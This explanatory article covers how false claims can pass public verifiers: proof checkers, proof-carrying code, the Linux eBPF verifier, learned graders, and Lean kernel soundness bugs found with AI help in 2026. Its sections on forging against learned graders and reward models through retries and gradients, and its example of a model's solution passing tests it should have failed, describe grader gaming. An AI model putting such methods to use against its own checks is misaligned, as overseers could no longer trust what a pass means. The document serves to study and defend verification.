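# Forging passing evidence against verifiers whose checking code is public

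## What a public verifier checks, and how a false claim can pass

A verifier, or checker, is a procedure that takes a claim and evidence for it, then accepts or rejects the claim. Examples include the program that confirms the digital signature on a software update, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, and a test suite that decides whether submitted code works. The party that supplies the evidence is called the prover, whether or not it is honest. The evidence may be a certificate, which the verifier checks without further communication with the prover, or a transcript, which is a record of a process offered as evidence that the process took place correctly. The process could be an exchange of messages or the training of a machine-learning model.

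Publishing a verifier's code lets anyone repeat the check. It also lets a dishonest prover study the code to look for a forgery, which is evidence that the verifier accepts for a false claim. How much studying the code helps the prover depends on why passing the check is supposed to show that a claim is true, and that reason varies greatly between verifiers.

### Completeness and soundness

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) give three requirements for a proof procedure. It should be possible to "prove" a true theorem, it should be impossible to "prove" a false one, and checking a proof should be quick, however long it took to find. The first requirement is now called completeness, and the second is called soundness.

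For certificates the formal version is short. Write L for the set of true claims, x for a claim, u for a certificate and M for the verifier, with M(x, u) = 1 when it accepts and 0 when it rejects. Bishnu (2010), in *Interactive Proofs*, splits the textbook definition into two halves:

- Completeness: if x ∈ L, there is some u with M(x, u) = 1.
- Soundness: if x ∉ L, then M(x, u) = 0 for every u.

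Both the length of u and the running time of M must stay below some fixed power of the length of x. Completeness requires only that an honest prover have one good certificate, whereas soundness has to hold against every string that anyone could submit. Neither property is much use without the other, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete.

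Some verifiers flip coins and exchange messages with the prover, and then the guarantees become probabilities. Let ⟨P, V⟩(x) stand for the answer of verifier V after an exchange with prover P about claim x. Tramèr (2019), in *Interactive Proofs*, gives the standard form:

- Completeness: if x ∈ L, the honest prover P achieves Pr[⟨P, V⟩(x) = 1] ≥ 2/3.
- Soundness: if x ∉ L, every prover P*, however it cheats, has Pr[⟨P*, V⟩(x) = 1] ≤ 1/3.

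The constants are arbitrary. Running the exchange many times and taking the majority answer pushes both errors as close to zero as anyone likes.

In an example from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, the verifier uses coin flips to detect a false claim. The prover claims that y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no square number leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. The verifier picks a random number z that shares no factor with x, flips a coin, and sends the remainder of z² on heads or of z²y on tails. The prover must then say how the coin landed. If the claim is true, z² is a square modulo x and z²y never is, so a prover with enough computing power can always tell them apart. If the claim is false, both are random squares, and the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim passes twenty rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million.

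Everything about this verifier can be public except its coin flips, which do not happen until the exchange begins. An unpredictable question based on these flips is called a challenge. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, whoever runs the verifier only needs to trust their own coin flips, and does not need to trust the prover or know its program.

### Three grounds for believing a pass

A public verifier is most secure when no passing certificate exists for a false claim. For example, a checker given the claim "8051 is composite" and the certificate 83 × 97 confirms that both factors are whole numbers greater than 1 and that their product is 8051. The claim "8053 is composite" is false because 8053 is prime. No two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8053, so every certificate fails, even if the forger has the source code and unlimited time and computing power.

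Programmers can write ordinary software using certifying algorithms, which return an output together with a witness that the output is right. A separate checker reads both. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, a 2013 paper on proving such checkers correct, illustrates this with the greatest common divisor. For 84 and 30, the program returns 6 and also the integers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, which equals 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The user doesn't need to know how the program found these numbers.

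A weaker ground for trusting a verifier is that forgeries exist but nobody can find one. Digital signatures work this way. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, so even for a message the holder never signed, there is a string of bits that the public verifier would accept. The scheme's security depends on that string being hard to find without the key.

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) defines a general notion of proof in which false statements may also have proofs, but finding them is hard. Each proof is a short string offered as evidence for the result of a long computation. The definition models the prover's main tool as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a random value for each new query. A security parameter k sets how hard cheating should be. For any false claim, a cheating prover that queries the oracle at most 2^(ak) times succeeds with probability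 at most 2^(−bk), where a and b are positive constants of the system and k is large enough for the length of the claim. Doubling k squares both bounds, which raises the number of queries allowed and lowers the maximum chance of success.

The existence of a classical proof is enough to convince, but Micali observes that a computationally sound proof convinces only someone who also believes that whoever produced it had limited computing power.

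The belief that signatures are hard to forge can turn out wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its signature standard ML-DSA as "believed to be secure", which is accurate, since nobody has proved that forging is hard. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used one of the company's AI models to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) adds that the attack affects no production system. Against a weaker version of HAWK, the attack runs in a few hours, recovers keys and signs chosen messages, according to the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Nobody had changed the verification code, but for that weaker version a pass was no longer evidence that the key's holder had signed.

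The third ground, and the weakest, is that passing has gone together with truth on past data. A learned grader, such as a neural network trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, has nothing firmer behind it. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out what kind of guarantee this can give. They consider verifiers that read a step-by-step solution and flag the first wrong step. Suppose the right verifier is one of a finite class H of candidates, and the designer picks any candidate that makes no mistake on m labelled examples drawn from a distribution D. A candidate with error rate ε or more survives all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Summing over the candidates gives the number of examples needed:

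m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

With that many examples, the chosen verifier has an error rate of at most ε on new examples from D, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, about 1,840 examples are enough.

The guarantee covers only solutions drawn "from D", and the same paper calls it "not secure against adaptive use". A reasoner that learns which step failed will replace it and try again until something passes. By then, the solution no longer comes from the distribution on which the error rate was measured. This can happen without any dishonesty, but a forger does it on purpose.

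Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger learned verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution, whatever its origin. If the designer has only one random correct solution for each training problem, the number of examples needed to train it can grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm, so a million candidates may require millions of examples.

Insisting on soundness also reduces completeness. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that learn as they go and may accept only a fixed number of wrong steps. For some classes of verifier, letting the verifier accept one more wrong step prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrongful rejections. This is probably part of why designers of learned graders tolerate some false passes.

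### What public code gives a forger

A forger with a copy of the verifier can test candidates in private, as many as the budget allows. Nobody logs the failures or limits the rate, and the outside world sees only the candidate that passed. (Hiding the code would restrict the trials, though secrecy has costs of its own.)

When the verifier is a learned grader with public weights, the forger can also compute gradients, which show the direction and rate at which the score moves for each small change to the input. The forger can then adjust the input step by step towards a pass instead of guessing.

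Guessing alone goes a long way. Let ε be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and let the forger make n independent tries. All of them fail with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

The expression used to weed out bad graders during training also describes how repeated tries help a forger. If 1% of wrong answers pass, a single try has a 1% chance of success, 69 tries give an even chance, and 300 tries give about 95%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. In general, if a fraction ε of wrong answers pass, about 3/ε tries give a 95% chance. Cutting the error rate to one in a million therefore raises the number of tries needed to about three million, which is not much protection when each try takes a millisecond.

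The same arithmetic shows why it matters so much what a verifier's soundness rests on. Where no forgery exists, ε is zero and retrying achieves nothing. If a blind guess at a signature passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a machine making a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in 800 million of success, so the real danger is a better method than guessing.

The formula makes a strong assumption that tries are independent. If they aren't, the forger's chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. It is higher when the forger learns from rejections. It can be lower because an average error rate of 1% might come from a verifier that accepts every forgery on one problem in a hundred and none on the rest. In that case, making 300 tries at a randomly chosen problem is no more likely to succeed than making one.

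A pass is weaker evidence after retries, even when the prover is honest. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write solutions to programming exercises until one passed the exercise's standard tests, then ran the passing solutions against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the hidden tests more often. For some models, they failed so often that no number of retries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model. False passes also became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the models passed the easy exercises early and kept retrying the hard ones. When the researchers counted a false pass as four times as bad as a correct solution was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they treated computing as free.

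The share of passing answers that are right depends on how often the prover is right, as well as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a prover is right one time in ten, about 92% of its passing answers are right. If the problem is harder and the prover is right one time in a thousand, the figure falls to 9% with the same verifier. More retries do not change either percentage. In the limiting case, a forger submits only wrong answers, so none of its passing answers are right.

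### Where a pass and the truth come apart

Sometimes the stated claim differs from the intended one. If a buyer needs the product of two large primes but runs a checker that tests only whether a number is composite, the checker will correctly pass a number with small factors. Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this specification risk in *Lean*, lecture notes on the proof assistant of that name. No checker can remove this risk, because the software has access only to the formal statement, not to what its author meant.

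A false claim can pass if the checker has a bug. For example, if the composite-number checker omits the condition that both factors exceed 1, it accepts 1 × 8053 as proof that 8053, a prime, is composite. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) notes that with certifying algorithms, an error goes unnoticed only if the program gives a wrong output and the checker also misses the invalid certificate. This protects well against accidents, since both faults would have to occur together, but less well against a forger, who supplies the wrong output deliberately and needs only the second fault. Designers therefore try to keep checkers small, as proof assistants do by sending every step through a short program called the kernel.

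Even flawless checking code depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a pass to be reliable. This includes the checker, the compiler, the axioms, the definitions and the hardware. Cryptographic verifiers also rely on assumptions about what is hard to compute, and the attack on HAWK shows one of those assumptions failing. The trusted base also includes the verifier's randomness. In the exchange about squares, a prover who could predict the verifier's coin flips would name every one correctly and pass with a false claim every time.

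Finally, a score from tests or a learned grader only approximates the goal. In one exercise that Stroebl and colleagues examined, the task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. The tests ran as written and had no bug in the usual sense. Judge models (language models that grade another system's output) and reward models (whose scores are used to train models or select outputs) leave the same kind of gap, but they have no list of test cases that someone could read to find it.

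## Proof-carrying code: checking an untrusted program before running it

A public checker for "8051 is composite" is secure because a false claim of that kind has no passing certificate. Proof-carrying code aims at the same security for the claim that a program is safe to run. A typical user of the method is an operating system that lets people install small programs of their own inside its core, where a faulty program could overwrite any memory on the machine. (Programmers call that core a kernel too, but it has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.)

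Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the supplier of an untrusted program should attach a formal proof that it obeys a safety policy, which the operating system has published in advance. The supplier (the "code producer") is the prover, and the operating system (the "code consumer") runs the verifier. After one successful check, the consumer can run the program at full speed, with no further checks and no need to know who wrote it.

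### From safety policy to proof check

The policy includes a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees each time it calls the program. It also lists the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use. The last part is a verification-condition generator, a procedure that reads machine code and produces a logical formula; if the formula is true, the code is safe.

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, short programs that inspect each incoming network packet and decide whether an application wants it. The consumer promises that register r1 holds the packet's address, that register r2 holds its length, and that the length is at least 64 bytes. Write rd(a) for "the program may read the 8-byte word at address a". The part of the precondition that lets a filter read the packet is then:

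for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + i)

Take a filter with only two instructions. It loads the word at offset 8 of the packet into register r0, where the consumer expects the answer, and then returns. The generator starts at the end of the code and works backwards:

- A return contributes the postcondition, which is what must hold when the program finishes. For packet filters this is simply "true".
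- A load from address a adds the condition rd(a), and a store to address a adds wr(a), the matching permission to write.
- An instruction that changes a register, whether by loading or by arithmetic, makes the generator replace that register in the later conditions with its new value.
- A branch adds one implication for each way it can go.

Writing Pre for the whole precondition, the formula for this filter is:

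for all register values and memory contents, Pre ⇒ rd(r1 + 8)

The producer must prove that the precondition implies rd(r1 + 8). The precondition requires r2 to be at least 64, so 8 < r2. Since 8 is also a nonnegative multiple of 8, setting i = 8 in the reading rule gives rd(r1 + 8). A formal proof must include each of these steps, including the arithmetic, which needs care because sums in a 64-bit register wrap around at 2⁶⁴. Even x + y − y = x requires the assumption that x is a valid register value.

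The consumer generates the formula itself by running its own generator on the code it received, then checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. Necula and Lee write their proofs in LF, a notation in which each formula corresponds to a type and each proof of it to an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means type-checking an expression, and their type checker is about five pages of C.

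A pass implies safety because of a theorem about an idealised processor that stops if an instruction tries to read or write without permission. Under the theorem, if the formula has a proof and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the idealised processor never stops for this reason. A real processor doesn't make these checks, but it behaves identically on a program that would pass them all.

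### Altered code and altered proofs

Suppose someone changes the two-instruction filter on its way to the consumer and leaves the proof alone.

| Change to the code | Condition the consumer now needs | Does the old proof pass? | Could a new proof pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at offset 16 | rd(r1 + 16) | No | Yes |
| Read at offset 4 | rd(r1 + 4) | No | No, 4 is not a multiple of 8 |
| Read at offset 4096 | rd(r1 + 4096) | No | No, the packet may be shorter |
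| Put the result in r4 instead of r0 | rd(r1 + 8) | Yes | Yes |

A producer who needs to read offset 4096 can add a test so that the filter does so only if the packet is longer than 4096 bytes. The condition becomes "if 4096 < r2, then rd(r1 + 4096)", which follows from the precondition.

If someone alters the proof instead, the consumer rejects it if it is no longer valid or if it now proves a different formula. If it is still a valid proof of the right formula, the change did no harm. Necula concludes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the method is "intrinsically safe" because most tampering causes a rejection, and code that still passes after tampering is safe anyway.

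The claim covers only safety. The filter in the table's last row is safe but useless, because it never sets r0 and so returns whatever that register happened to contain. In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) calls this proof aliasing, where one proof can fit two different programs. Vanegue warns against treating a valid proof as a sign that the program is the intended one, and recommends using cryptographic signatures as well. That is good advice, though aliasing doesn't make the proof system unsound, because the proof isn't meant to identify the program.

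Necula's argument rests on several assumptions. The generator and the proof checker must work correctly, and the axioms must be true. The consumer must satisfy the precondition on every call. The idealised processor must match the real one wherever it matters, and Vanegue points out that a model can leave out operations the hardware performs.

The policy must also match its author's intent. Necula and Lee informally describe their policy as restricting reads to the packet and a small scratch area, but for a 65-byte packet, the formal rule allows an 8-byte read at offset 64, and the last seven of those bytes lie beyond the packet. This is harmless if the operating system keeps nothing sensitive there, but no proof about the filter can establish that.

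### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four realistic filters by hand in assembly language and produced a proof for each. They measured the checking time on a 175 MHz DEC Alpha workstation.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Whole file, with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
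| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A theorem prover that its makers call "a toy" took 5 to 10 seconds to find them, and sometimes needed a programmer to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. Checking the proofs was therefore thousands of times faster than finding them.

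The usual alternative at the time was the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. BPF filters were about ten times slower than proof-carrying ones. For the TCP filter, proof-carrying code ran enough faster than BPF to make up the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the measured network. Against software fault isolation, which inserts run-time checks into the code and has less overhead than BPF, it took 28,000 packets.

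These were easy cases, since none of the filters contains a loop. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction checksum routine that has one. The consumer could check its proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but the programmers had to write by hand the loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee considered this the main obstacle to automatic proofs for general machine code. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, although none of their examples did.

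Compilers can avoid much of the difficulty because they already have the information needed to show that the code they produce is safe. In *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) describe Special J, a compiler from their company, Cedilla Systems. It turns Java programs into machine code for Intel processors and attaches a proof that the result respects Java's typing rules. The proofs were 10–40% of the size of the code.

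### When the generator or an axiom is wrong

In this architecture, bugs in the producer's tools don't endanger anyone, since the consumer will reject a bad proof. The consumer's own generator has no such protection, and Colby and colleagues say it must be free of bugs. This was a demanding requirement for a program as large as the Cedilla generator, which was 23,000 lines of C. Appel (2001), who reports that figure in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, says a bug in the generator "will lead to the wrong formula being proved and checked".

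For example, suppose a generator omitted the read condition for one kind of load instruction. For a filter that used this instruction to read at offset 4096, it would produce the formula Pre ⇒ true, which has a short, valid proof. The proof checker would correctly accept the proof, and the consumer would run unsafe code. Anyone with the generator's source could look for such an omission before submitting anything. Honest producers might never notice it, because both sides used the same generator in the system that Colby and colleagues demonstrated.

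The best-documented soundness failure in an early system came from a false axiom in Special J. League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, a doctoral defence at Yale, reported that the axiom went undetected for more than three years and called it "a major security hole".

The axiom concerned method calls. A Java object carries a pointer to a table of its class's methods. To call a method, compiled code finds it in the object's table and passes it the object. *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003) states the rule that the object passed must be the one that supplied the method, or at least belong to exactly the same class at run time. Having the same declared class isn't enough. *A Simple Typed Intermediate Language for Object-Oriented Languages* (Chen and Tarditi, 2005) illustrates the danger with a class of points and a subclass that adds a second coordinate. If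 a program takes the distance method from an object of the subclass and applies it to an ordinary point, the method reads a coordinate that isn't there.

Special J's logic labelled objects and methods with class names, and the faulty axiom allowed this mismatch. League showed that a program could use the mismatch to make the machine treat an ordinary integer as a memory address, which defeats memory safety. A producer could attach a valid proof to such a program.

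League proposed fixing this in a new compiler by giving the unknown run-time class of each object its own name in the type system. A method taken from one object then accepts only objects with the same name. Chen and Tarditi achieve the same with a simpler notation. The mismatched call fails to type-check in both systems, and each comes with a proof that its typing rules are sound.

### Moving the machine into the logic

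Appel's foundational proof-carrying code removes the verification-condition generator from the trusted base and no longer accepts typing rules as axioms. It starts from ordinary higher-order logic and a few axioms of arithmetic, and everything else must be defined or proved.

The definitions describe the processor directly. A machine state is a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of each register and m the contents of each memory address. Each instruction is a relation between the state before it, (r, m), and the state after it, (r′, m′). For an instruction that loads register i from the address r(j) + c, the relation holds when all of these are true:

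- r′(i) = m(r(j) + c)
- readable(r(j) + c)
- every other general register keeps its value, and m′ = m

The second condition is the safety policy. In Appel's simplest example, readable(x) means 0 ≤ x < 1000. If a program tries to load from address 5000, no next state satisfies the relation, although a real processor would keep running. A state is safe if every state reachable from it has a next state. A program is safe if it starts in a safe state wherever the consumer loads it in memory.

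The producer must now prove this statement about the actual sequence of numbers that makes up the program. The consumer has no generator that could write the wrong formula. A producer who wants to use a typing rule for method calls must first prove it as a lemma about the machine. Special J's false axiom could not have entered such a system unnoticed, because it would have needed a proof.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a small checker of this kind for the Sparc processor, in which a user must trust 2,668 lines. Of these, 803 are a C program that reads and checks the proof and then loads and runs the code. The other 1,865 define the logic, the arithmetic, the processor and the meaning of "safe". Special J had about 36,000 trusted lines, and Java virtual machines of the time had between 50,000 and 200,000.

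Appel and colleagues cite a finding that the first Java-enabled browsers had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J would have had twelve bugs and the small checker about one. The rate may not apply to a different kind of program. The better argument for a small checker is that one person can read all of it.

The designers added a 428-line parser to the checker so that people could read the definitions it relies on. Without the parser, they would have had to supply the definitions as a graph of 22,270 nodes, which nobody could have reviewed. The designers also avoided library functions, in case an adversary could exploit a bug in one.

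Seventy per cent of the trusted base is now specification, and an error there is as serious as an error in the old generator. "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," Appel and colleagues write. Leaving an instruction out of the definitions is harmless, because the checker treats that instruction as illegal and rejects programs that use it. But if an instruction is defined incorrectly, the proof would describe a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

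The smaller trusted base also makes the producer's work harder, because proofs have to build up type systems from the foundations of mathematics. Appel's first attempt could not handle records whose fields change. *The Open Verifier Framework for Foundational Verifiers* (Chang, Chlipala and colleagues, 2005) lets producers supply their own verifier as an untrusted extension. This verifier has to justify its steps to a trusted framework, which the framework's designers proved sound.

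Verification-condition generators are still common in tools that programmers use to check their own software, and bugs in them are still common too. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan note in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that both the verifier and the compiler of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, have had soundness bugs. They built a generator for a subset of Dafny and proved it correct. Boogie, a widely used verifier, is too large and changes too often for a full proof, so *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) instead checks each successful run separately. A bug then matters only if it affected the run being checked.

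### The Linux verifier, which needs no proof

eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley Packet Filter in Linux, runs users' programs inside the operating system for networking, monitoring and security. A verifier examines each program first, and then Linux usually translates it to machine code so that it runs fast. The programmer supplies no proof, so the verifier has to establish that the program is safe from the code alone. The verifier's main source file has more than 20,000 lines.

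It follows the possible paths through the program and records what it knows about each register. If a program keeps only the lowest eight bits of an unknown number, the result lies between 0 and 255, so the program may use it as an index into a 256-byte buffer. This is called range analysis. Let A be the set of values that a register might hold, f an operation, and F(A) the set that the verifier computes for the result. The analysis is sound if, for every operation:

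x ∈ A ⇒ f(x) ∈ F(A)

If the eBPF verifier calculates too small a set of possible values for an index, it can accept an unsafe program whose index falls outside the buffer. Too large a set leads it to reject some safe programs. Linux developers have patched several bugs that made the set too small. In 2020 they removed faulty code that computed bounds for 32-bit operations (CVE-2020-8835 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), and in 2021 they corrected the 32-bit bounds for bitwise operations such as AND and OR (CVE-2021-3490). Both bugs let accepted programs read and write memory out of bounds. Many Linux distributions now allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs, which reduces the number of possible forgers.

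Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, checked the range analysis automatically. Their tool translates the relevant Linux C code into formulas and tests them against the soundness condition. They applied it to 16 versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, found new bugs in older versions and proved that the range analysis in the newest is sound. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the verifier, where developers fixed a bug the same year that had marked unsafe paths as safe (CVE-2023-2163). The bug was in the part that skips paths it treats as equivalent to ones already checked.

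Proofs have since returned as a way to reduce wrongful rejections. In *Prove It to the Kernel*, Sun and Su (2025) propose that when the range analysis is too coarse to accept a program, Linux should express the missing fact as a formula and send it to software outside the operating system to be proved. Linux then checks the proof and continues with the narrower range. As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the hard search for a proof happens outside the operating system. However, the trusted base still includes the existing verifier, and it now also includes the code that writes the formulas. A bug in that code could again result in a valid proof of the wrong formula.

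## Bugs in proof assistants and the use of several checkers

The kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean does the same job as the small checker that Appel and colleagues built, but people rely on it for claims of every kind, from pure mathematics to software correctness. AI systems now write many of the proofs, and some are millions of lines long. Nobody will read those, so anyone who believes them is trusting the kernel. During 2026, people working with AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other Lean proof checkers.

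### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean and Rocq (a proof assistant formerly called Coq) treat each claim as a type and each proof as an expression of that type, as Necula and Lee did. Such an expression is a proof term. Take the claim that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold, written A ∧ B → B ∧ A. A proof of it is a function that turns any proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B ∧ A:

h ↦ (h.2, h.1)

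Here h stands for a proof of A ∧ B. Its first half, h.1, is a proof of A, and its second half, h.2, is a proof of B. Logicians call taking out a part in this way a projection. The kernel works outwards from the smallest parts:

- h has type A ∧ B, by assumption.
- h.2 therefore has type B, and h.1 has type A.
- The pair (h.2, h.1) has type B ∧ A.
- The whole function has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A.

The last type matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. If someone swaps the two halves, the kernel computes the type A ∧ B → A ∧ B, which does not match the theorem, and rejects the proof.

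Sometimes the kernel has to compute to check whether two types match. The usual proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is a term of type x = x, and it passes because the kernel computes 2 + 2 and gets 4. Long proofs need many of these comparisons, so the kernel stores the results for reuse.

The kernel also processes definitions of new data types, and several of the 2026 bugs were in the code that does this. A definition lists the ways to build a value, known as constructors. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel uses this list to generate a recursor, a rule for handling any value of the type by covering each constructor in turn. For the natural numbers, the recursor is ordinary proof by induction.

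Most of a proof assistant lies outside the kernel. People write proofs in a convenient language, and a large program called the elaborator translates them into terms. A bug in the elaborator may produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it. Lean also lets users write metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can pass terms directly to the kernel.

### From one proof of False to every theorem

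Lean defines False as a data type with no constructors, so it should be unprovable. Its recursor takes one case per constructor. False has none, so the recursor needs no cases and gives a function of type False → P for every claim P. If a bug makes the checker accept a term t of type False, a forger can apply this function to t and prove any claim.

The same t lets anyone disprove any claim C in Lean as easily as prove it. Lean defines "not C" as C → False, so the function h ↦ t, which ignores its input and returns t, disproves C.

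A soundness bug in a kernel is very different from a learned grader's 1% error rate, because one such bug gives every false claim a passing certificate. If the logic is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly, no false claim has a passing certificate.

### Stérin's experiment and the first July bug

Lean's developers kept its logic simpler than Rocq's partly because they had seen regular reports of soundness bugs in Rocq's kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) attributes those bugs to complicated interactions between features. It adds that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history.

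In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search several kernels for bugs. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda (Chris Bailey's separate Lean checker, written in Rust), one in lean4lean (Mario Carneiro's checker, written in Lean itself), and none in Lean's official kernel. The results matched the reputations of Rocq and Lean. However, finding none in the official kernel was evidence of its soundness only to the extent that the search was thorough, and stronger models were released within months.

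On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug in the official kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It involved free variables, which are variables that nothing in the term introduces. Deleting "h ↦" from the proof above leaves (h.2, h.1), which depends on a proof h that nobody has supplied. The kernel already rejected free variables in definitions and theorems, but it did not check for them in "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The fix applies the same check to opaque declarations.

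A forger could exploit the bug only by running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's tool for checking proofs from possibly dishonest sources.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The "disproof" passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

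*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's chief architect, explains how the bug worked. The flaw was in the kernel's treatment of nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process a nested type, the kernel replaces the inner part with an auxiliary type that it generates. Some types have a phantom parameter, which is a parameter that appears in none of their data. When a forger used such a type in the nested position, the auxiliary type omitted the phantom parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-typed expression there could lead to a proof of False.

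Nanoda did check that expression, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of the type that a projection such as h.1 takes a part from. Kumar's proof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it where the official kernel did not check.

| Checker | Did it examine the hidden expression? | Verdict on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | No | Accept |
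| Nanoda, one week old | Yes, but misjudged it | Accept |
| Nanoda, up to date | Yes | Reject |

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. One hour later, Lean's developers pushed a fix that makes the kernel check the missing arguments. A later change makes it reject nested types whose parameters don't behave as parameters should. Lean4lean had the same bug because its code for data types is a port of the official kernel's code.

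Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the nonprofit that develops it, suggested that the two bugs were discovered at about the same time because models able to find them had just become available.

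Comparator gave no protection this time, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Since Kumar's trick needs a metaprogram to send the faulty definition directly to the kernel, some users proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected this. A forger can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled proof files directly or altering the program's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms wherever they come from, and soundness can't depend on the elaborator refusing to build them.

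### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the official kernel using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The first results led to six fixes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three of these corrected soundness bugs, and a fourth may have done so.

The most serious of the three bugs concerned levels, the labels that Lean uses to sort types and to tell propositions from data. The kernel did not recognise that some level expressions can turn out to mean "proposition", and now it does. Exporting the proof and checking it in a separate process did not catch this bug. The second bug let a forger choose names that clashed with those the kernel generates for nested types. The kernel now rejects such names. The third was in the module system, which controls what one file can use from another. Nanoda rejected the proofs that exploited these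 bugs.

Selsam later reported three more ways to prove False, also found with OpenAI's internal models, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes all three and their fixes.

One bug was in how the kernel stored comparisons. The kernel's equality test gives no false positives but misses some equalities that hold, so it could confirm that a = b and b = c while failing to confirm that a = c. The kernel grouped terms it had found equal, and once a, b and c were in one group, it would accept a = c. The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had made before. A forger could exploit this to obtain a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule, and then use that recursor to prove False. The kernel now stores each result only for the exact pair it compared.

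Another bug allowed a proof to carry data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same claim as equal. If one proof of a claim could contain the number 0 and another the number 1, and a projection could extract the numbers, then 0 = 1 would follow, and from it False. The kernel forbids such projections, but first it must determine whether a type is a proposition. When that computation got stuck, the old code treated the type as ordinary data and skipped the rule. The kernel now rejects the term. Nanoda also accepted the forged proof that exploited this flaw, but lean4lean probably did not have the flaw.

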